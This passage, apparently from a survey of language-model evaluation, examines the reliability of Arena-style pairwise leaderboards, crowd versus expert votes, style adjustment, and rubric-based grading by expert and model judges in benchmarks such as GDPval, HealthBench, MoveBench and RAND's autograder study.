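The main results exclude the hardest comparisons. Whenever two models were within one percentage point of accuracy, Remeli and Hardt removed one of them, which eliminated 13% to 29% of the models on each benchmark. Restoring them on GSM8K increased the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. But the 14 extra models created 469 new pairs, and most of those were probably between models far apart in accuracy. The small drop in tau therefore doesn't show that the judge can correctly rank models with nearly equal accuracy.

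The experiment also required questions with correct answers, so it cannot show what a pairwise ranking measures when people ask for a poem or personal advice. Remeli and Hardt did not test models that developers had trained to win comparisons, and such training is a practical concern on public leaderboards.

### Agreement between voters and experts

The best-known public leaderboard, now called Arena, was previously named Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Voters do not know which two models they are comparing. The site's operators say that good evaluation should reflect everyday users, "not just expert opinion", so by their standard disagreement with experts is not necessarily a fault, though it is one if readers take the ranking as a measure of accuracy.

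Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in expert ratings, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. That vote was clearly wrong, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two careful reviewers would disagree with each other.

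Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons that two crowd workers and two screened experts had each labelled. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of them, counting a tie as a verdict. On the 2,885 comparisons where both pairs agreed internally, the crowd workers and the experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The crowd workers were paid, so volunteers on a public site might do worse.

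Agreement seems to be higher when voters have something to check. *BigCodeArena* (2025) lets voters run the programs that two models have written. Two experienced programmers reviewed 470 of these votes and agreed with 80.4% and 86.0% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). On *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers about scientific literature, a check of 133 public votes found 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% debatable and 9.0% incorrect. On *Ideation Arena* (2026), where researchers compare AI-generated research ideas, expert voters agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time.

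*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that a small share of careless votes can noticeably shift a model's rank. They are hard to filter out because conscientious people also disagree about subjective prompts. Some sites check for inattention by occasionally showing a plainly off-topic answer. Voters on *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day event held at an AI conference and online, passed 100 of 102 such checks. This rules out random clicking by most of them, but an irrelevant answer is much easier to notice than a factual error.

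Averaging can produce a stable ranking from votes that often conflict. In *Ideation Arena*, rankings from random halves of the voters had an average Spearman correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. In Jha's data, the experts and the crowd workers put the six models in the same order. Jha warns that this agreement depended on the gaps between those models. Switching from one group of raters to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 points. Jha estimates that, with changes of that size, the chance of at least one model changing places is 28% for six models, 86% for ten and almost 100% for twenty, while public leaderboards often list over a hundred.

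### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ranking to confirm the change.

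| Source of comparisons | Who judged | Comparisons | Removals sufficient to change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 |

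In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. Losses to much weaker opponents have a large influence because the ranking model assigns them such a low probability.

This is a worst case, since no ordinary accident would remove exactly those two votes. It shows that the top two models were practically tied. A rule-based benchmark can be just as fragile. If one model solves 700 of 1,000 items and another solves 699, deleting two items that only the first solved reverses their order. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert raters and carefully chosen questions, but MT-Bench compared only six models, and a larger gap between the top two could explain the difference. Neither human-judged nor model-judged rankings were consistently more fragile.

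It takes many votes to separate models of similar strength. A 10-point lead on the usual scale means an expected win rate of 51.4%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 4,600 direct votes without ties. Chance can produce a gap of this size between identical models. In an example that Arena discusses, the same model was submitted twice and scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of roughly 20 points or more.

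Developers also benefit from chance when they test many versions and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for allowing this and reported that one company had privately tested 27 variants. Arena replied that its testing policy was public and open to every developer. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also promised to mark the scores of models tested alongside many others as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes. An 11-point gain raises a model's win rate only slightly, but it can change the order of models with close scores.

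### Adjusting public votes for style

Arena's operators acknowledged in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) that presentation influences votes, and they introduced a ranking adjusted for length and formatting. The adjustment adds these features to the Bradley-Terry model, as Remeli and Hardt later did with their judges. It estimates how much each feature raises the chance of a vote and excludes that effect from the language model's score.

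The style of answers can greatly affect how models rank. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government voting site. After allowing for which models wrote the answers, they found that each standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 16.8% for vocabulary variety and 8.3% for length. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, turning on the live site's style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

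It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that do not use votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had results for 38 of the ranked models. Its Spearman correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 with the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.635 with the ranking after all the adjustments. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although none of the differences was statistically clear. The main comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it could not test the largest changes.

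An adjustment can remove useful information along with bias. A longer answer may win because it looks impressive or because it is more complete, and researchers cannot tell which from the votes alone. To find out, they would have to change the presentation while keeping the content the same, as Remeli and Hardt did with echo. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

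Developers can also customise models to appeal to voters, as Meta did with the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered in April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for inspection and changed its rules. New sources of votes can bring new biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that votes taken during ordinary chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a correction for each bias and began counting those votes in May 2026.

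## Rubrics and expert graders for long answers

No answer key or program can score a legal memo, a training plan or a page of medical advice, so benchmarks for such work rely on experts or on judge models in their place. Judge models usually match expert opinion less closely than individual experts do. But experts often disagree with each other, so agreement with them is limited evidence of a judge model's accuracy. A detailed rubric makes each decision narrower, but a judge model's errors on the same answer tend to push its score in the same direction. The weights given to the criteria can also determine which model ranks first.

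### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI released two benchmarks of this kind in 2025. In HealthBench, models reply to 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the rubrics for scoring the replies. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop HealthBench. The leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but performance was a third lower in the worst case. Models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information, and an average score can hide this.

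*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks of paid professional work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. To grade a task, an expert from the same occupation compares a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Graders do not use a fixed rubric. On the 220 public tasks, each comparison took over an hour. Every model did each of these tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 verdicts per model.

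Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on layout and other visual qualities, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 also did better on plain text, and Claude on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The order of these two models therefore depends on how much graders care about presentation. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points when OpenAI prompted it to check the appearance of its files and avoid wordiness, and also improved the software around it.

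A win rate also doesn't show how badly a model lost. OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of GPT-5's answers as bad or catastrophic and about half as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version, contradicting the first expert.

OpenAI also built an experimental judge from GPT-5, but it still recommends expert grading. To compare graders, Patwardhan and colleagues counted matching verdicts as full agreement, opposite verdicts as none, and a tie against a win as half. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the judge and experts. These figures exclude 12 tasks that the judge could not grade reliably, such as those that require internet access.

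### What 71% agreement means

Graders who tossed coins would agree at least half the time, so the 5-point difference between the experts and the judge is larger than it looks. The experts covered about 42% of the distance from 50% to full agreement, and the judge covered about 31%.

Chance agreement is even higher for weak models, because they lose so often. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two experts who each picked it as the winner at random at that rate would agree on 78% of comparisons. For GPT-5, which won 39%, they would agree on 52%. This helps explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models.

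Expert disagreement also sets a ceiling for any judge. Suppose there are no ties and each comparison has a verdict that most experts would give. If each expert independently gives that verdict with probability a, two experts agree with probability:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 70.8% implies that a is about 0.82. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would therefore agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. If some comparisons are more contentious than others, the ceiling is lower still. For a judge that gives the majority verdict with probability g, agreement with one expert is:

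agreement = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a)

The judge's 65.7% implies that g is about 0.74, so under these assumptions the gap between the judge and an expert is about 8 points, not 5. A judge could also agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other and still be wrong fairly often.

Several experts give a better standard than one. If each is independently right 82% of the time, the majority of three is right about 92% of the time. As with panels of judges, a majority vote does not remove errors the experts share, such as a preference for attractive formatting. METR also had to allow for disagreement between experts in its study of code reviewers.

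Under Dorner and colleagues' worst-case rule, a judge that agrees with experts 65.7% of the time on each of two models is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their scores differ by at least about 69 points. The GPT-5 judge also agreed with experts less often on work from strong OpenAI models than on other work. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. This weakness does not affect GDPval's main ranking, which uses the experts' verdicts.

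### A rubric worked through

Suppose a user writes that their father has chest pain and asks whether an antacid would help. A doctor writes five yes-or-no criteria, and a judge applies them correctly to two models' answers:

| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | Yes | No |
| Explains that chest pain can mean a heart attack | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs such as sweating and breathlessness | No | Yes |
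| Asks whether the father has any of these signs | No | Yes |
| Uses short, plain sentences | Yes | Yes |

If each criterion is worth one point, B wins by 4 to 3. But the two criteria about warning signs overlap, because an answer that discusses symptoms will often meet both. Merging them gives each model 3 points out of 4. If the doctor instead keeps all five criteria and makes the one about the ambulance worth four points, A wins by 6 to 4. The ranking changes each time even though the judge makes no mistakes.

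*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model did industrial maintenance tasks with and without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, its clarity score rose from 61% to 92%, but its scores for retrieving data and for calling other agents in the right order did not change. How much its overall score improves therefore depends largely on how much weight clarity is given.

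Splitting a judgement into criteria does reduce random error. A judge that gives a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer, and errs 10% of the time, produces marks of 0 or 100 with a standard error of 30 points. With n equally weighted criteria, the same error rate on each, and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same answer, the standard error is:

standard error = 30 × √( (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n )

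Grading on five criteria lowers the typical error in a score to 13 points if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, five criteria lower it only to 20 points and twenty criteria to 17, and no number of criteria would lower it below 16. Graders may also make fewer errors on each criterion than on an overall grade, because it is easier to tell whether an answer mentions an ambulance than whether it is good.

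These gains require adding up the scores on the criteria. If an answer must meet every criterion to pass, as with FrontierCode's blockers, each extra criterion is another chance to reject a good answer.

One cause of correlated errors is halo, in which a grader's general impression tends to influence every criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured it as the correlation between a judge's marks for five writing skills after accounting for essay quality. When six inexpensive judges marked each skill in a separate request instead of all five together, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, but this takes five times as many requests. The study found no convincing evidence that judges show more halo than trained human raters.

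### Five judges on the same criteria

In practice, judges' disagreements about one answer hardly cancel out. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks in simulated apps and business software. Most tasks have a rubric, averaging about ten criteria, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets them all. Five judges graded the same 1,102 attempts, but no experts did, so the results show how far the judges agreed and not whether they were right.

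The intraclass correlation of the total scores was 0.78, which means that about 78% of the variation in a single judge's scores came from differences between the attempts and the rest from differences between the judges. On individual criteria, all five judges agreed 86.3% of the time, and any two of them about 94% of the time. But Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two graders and corrects for chance, was only 0.573. The published figures imply that the judges accepted about 92% of the criteria, so two judges would have agreed 85% of the time by chance.

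On a single criterion, two judges differed on average by 0.7% of the attempt's maximum score. With about nine criteria per attempt, these differences would add up to roughly 6.2% if none cancelled, and the judges' total scores did differ by 6.2% on average. If the direction of each disagreement had been random, about a fifth of the difference should have cancelled, so a judge that was stricter on one criterion was usually stricter on the others for the same attempt. A little cancellation is still possible because 0.7% is a rounded figure. Some attempts caused much more disagreement than others. For one in twenty, the average difference between two judges exceeded a quarter of the maximum score.

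The analysis does not show whether a different judge would reorder the leaderboard. The top four models succeeded on 56.5% to 58.5% of 644 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could change their order.

### Judges and experts in MoveBench and PHMForge

MoveBench, a benchmark for fitness and health coaching, compares judges with experts directly. It has 499 open questions with rubrics and 310 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Pro generated the questions and experts reviewed them. In a validation test, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *MoveBench*, had three experts score one model's answers to 30 open questions on 300 criteria. A senior expert then settled their disagreements to produce reference scores. Li and colleagues counted any score within 0.2 of the reference as a match:

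| Grader | Criteria matching the reference |
|---|---|
| The three experts | 86%, 81% and 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% |

The experts had an advantage because the senior expert built the reference from their scores. Claude's figure includes 20 criteria with no recorded result, which are counted as failures. Without them, it would be 69%.

All the answers in the test came from Qwen3.5-27B, so the test cannot show whether the judges favour particular models. This is worth testing because GPT-5.2 was both a judge and one of the 15 models ranked, and it finished second. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company as another judge, finished first. However, Gemini 4 Argon came last on the open questions despite having a judge from its own family.

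Gemini 4 Argon also had the highest score on rule-graded multiple-choice questions with several correct options. Among 11 models with published scores for both formats, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0, so the rule-scored ranking could not have replaced the judged one. This does not show that the judges ranked the models wrongly, because the formats test different skills and most models had similar multiple-choice scores.

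The judges' repeatability is also in doubt. Li and colleagues report scores from three runs of each judge, and the scores of all three judges fell from run to run. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.97 to 0.76, a drop twice as large as the 0.105 gap between the best and worst models on the open questions. Random variation alone would make all three judges' scores fall this way only about once in 216 times, so something else may have changed between runs.

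MoveBench addresses the problem in the chest-pain example, where a dangerous answer can earn points for other qualities. It gives an open answer a score of zero if at least two of the three judges consider it unsafe. If each judge independently missed 20% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, this rule would catch about 90% of the unsafe answers and give zero to less than 1% of the safe ones. The rule would work less well if the judges tended to make the same errors.

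Human graders also did better than the judge in a small test of 30 scenarios from PHMForge, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Patel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between graders with the amount expected by chance and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. The judge reached 0.61, while human graders reached between 0.74 and 0.82 with each other. Erratic verdicts and consistently strict ones can both lower alpha, so the result does not show which problem the judge had.

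### RAND's comparison of grading methods

More elaborate instructions don't necessarily make a judge more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the experts' rubric and gives a mark in one step.
- **Yes-or-no list:** the judge checks each point in a separate request, and a program adds up the results.
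- **Weighted criteria:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights using artificial answers.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model expands the rubric with decision rules and examples.
- **Optimised instructions:** a program searches for the wording that works best on artificial answers.

The team tested these methods with five judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on material that people had already marked. Error is the average distance from the human mark, as a percentage of the scale's range. For essays marked from 1 to 6, an error of 20% is one full mark. The table averages the published errors over the five judges:

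| Material | Single rubric | Yes-or-no list | Weighted criteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | 12.9% | not tested | 15.6% | 13.5% | 25.8% |
| 596 replies to harmful requests | 11.9% | not tested | 25.7% | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| 48 answers on biology techniques | 16.8% | 14.6% | not tested | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| 70 attempts by agents to order DNA | 5.8% | 9.2% | not tested | 11.7% | 19.0% |

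The single rubric had the lowest average error in three of the four rows. In the biology row, the yes-or-no list helped the smaller judges but slightly increased the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

RAND's headline result is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker judges that also used a single rubric. On the harmful requests, for example, the error was 34.6% for Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, and 9.8% for GPT-4.1. The reduction therefore mainly shows the benefit of using a better model, and the table is a fairer comparison of the methods.

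Dev and colleagues suggest that extra detail added noise and that the tuned methods fitted the artificial essays too closely. Their data support the second explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini with weighted criteria had an error of 9.0% on the artificial essays and 14.2% on the real ones.

Some of the complex methods may have broken. With optimised instructions, four of the five judges had the same 18.8% error on the DNA orders. Different models are unlikely to match so closely unless they gave nearly every attempt the same mark. On harmful requests, four judges also had almost identical errors with the rewritten rubric.

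The single rubric may also have done well because it resembled the human grading. The essay experts gave one overall mark using the same rubric, so a judge with the same instructions was most likely to reproduce their marks. The biology experts gave one point for each item on a list, and the yes-or-no list was competitive there. If so, the results show how well each method imitates a particular group of graders rather than how well it measures quality.

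Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. In a small pilot, GPT-4.1 using this method came about 3 points closer to the experts' essay marks than three administrative assistants did. Marking 47 essays cost $0.19 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with each assistant. The study did not use reasoning models as judges or test whether the choice of method changes the ranking of the models.

### Strict and lenient judges

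A judge can put answers in a reasonable order and still give marks that are far too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) measured this severity in 12 judges, using 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, marked out of 1,000. The study was preregistered, meaning its hypotheses and tests were fixed before data collection.

Llama 3.3 70B's average mark was 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below it. Yet every judge's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant differences, so an evaluator who selects a judge by correlation would not notice how harsh or lenient it is. On English essays, the average marks of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

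A judge's severity matters greatly when a score has a fixed meaning. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under human marking but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Subtracting Nova Lite's average error, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, reduced this share to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed when they should have failed. Replacing a judge can also look like a change in quality. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark for the same essays by 133 points.

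Correcting for severity did not detectably change the order of the judges. The study ranked them by quadratically weighted kappa with the human marks, which gives large disagreements more weight. It estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the marks on the other half and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance could produce one of up to 0.107. The test could have missed smaller effects, and all the judges' kappas lay between 0.18 and 0.38.

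This ranks judges by their agreement with people, not models by the quality of their answers. If a judge is equally severe with every model, the models' order does not change, unless different judges mark different models.

Severity can also depend on the quality of the answer. On two of the four sets of English essays, every judge was harsher on better essays. Such a judge would narrow the gap between strong and weak models and make them harder to tell apart. On another set, most judges were more generous to better essays. To correct for this, an evaluator needs human marks for weak, average and strong answers on the same task.
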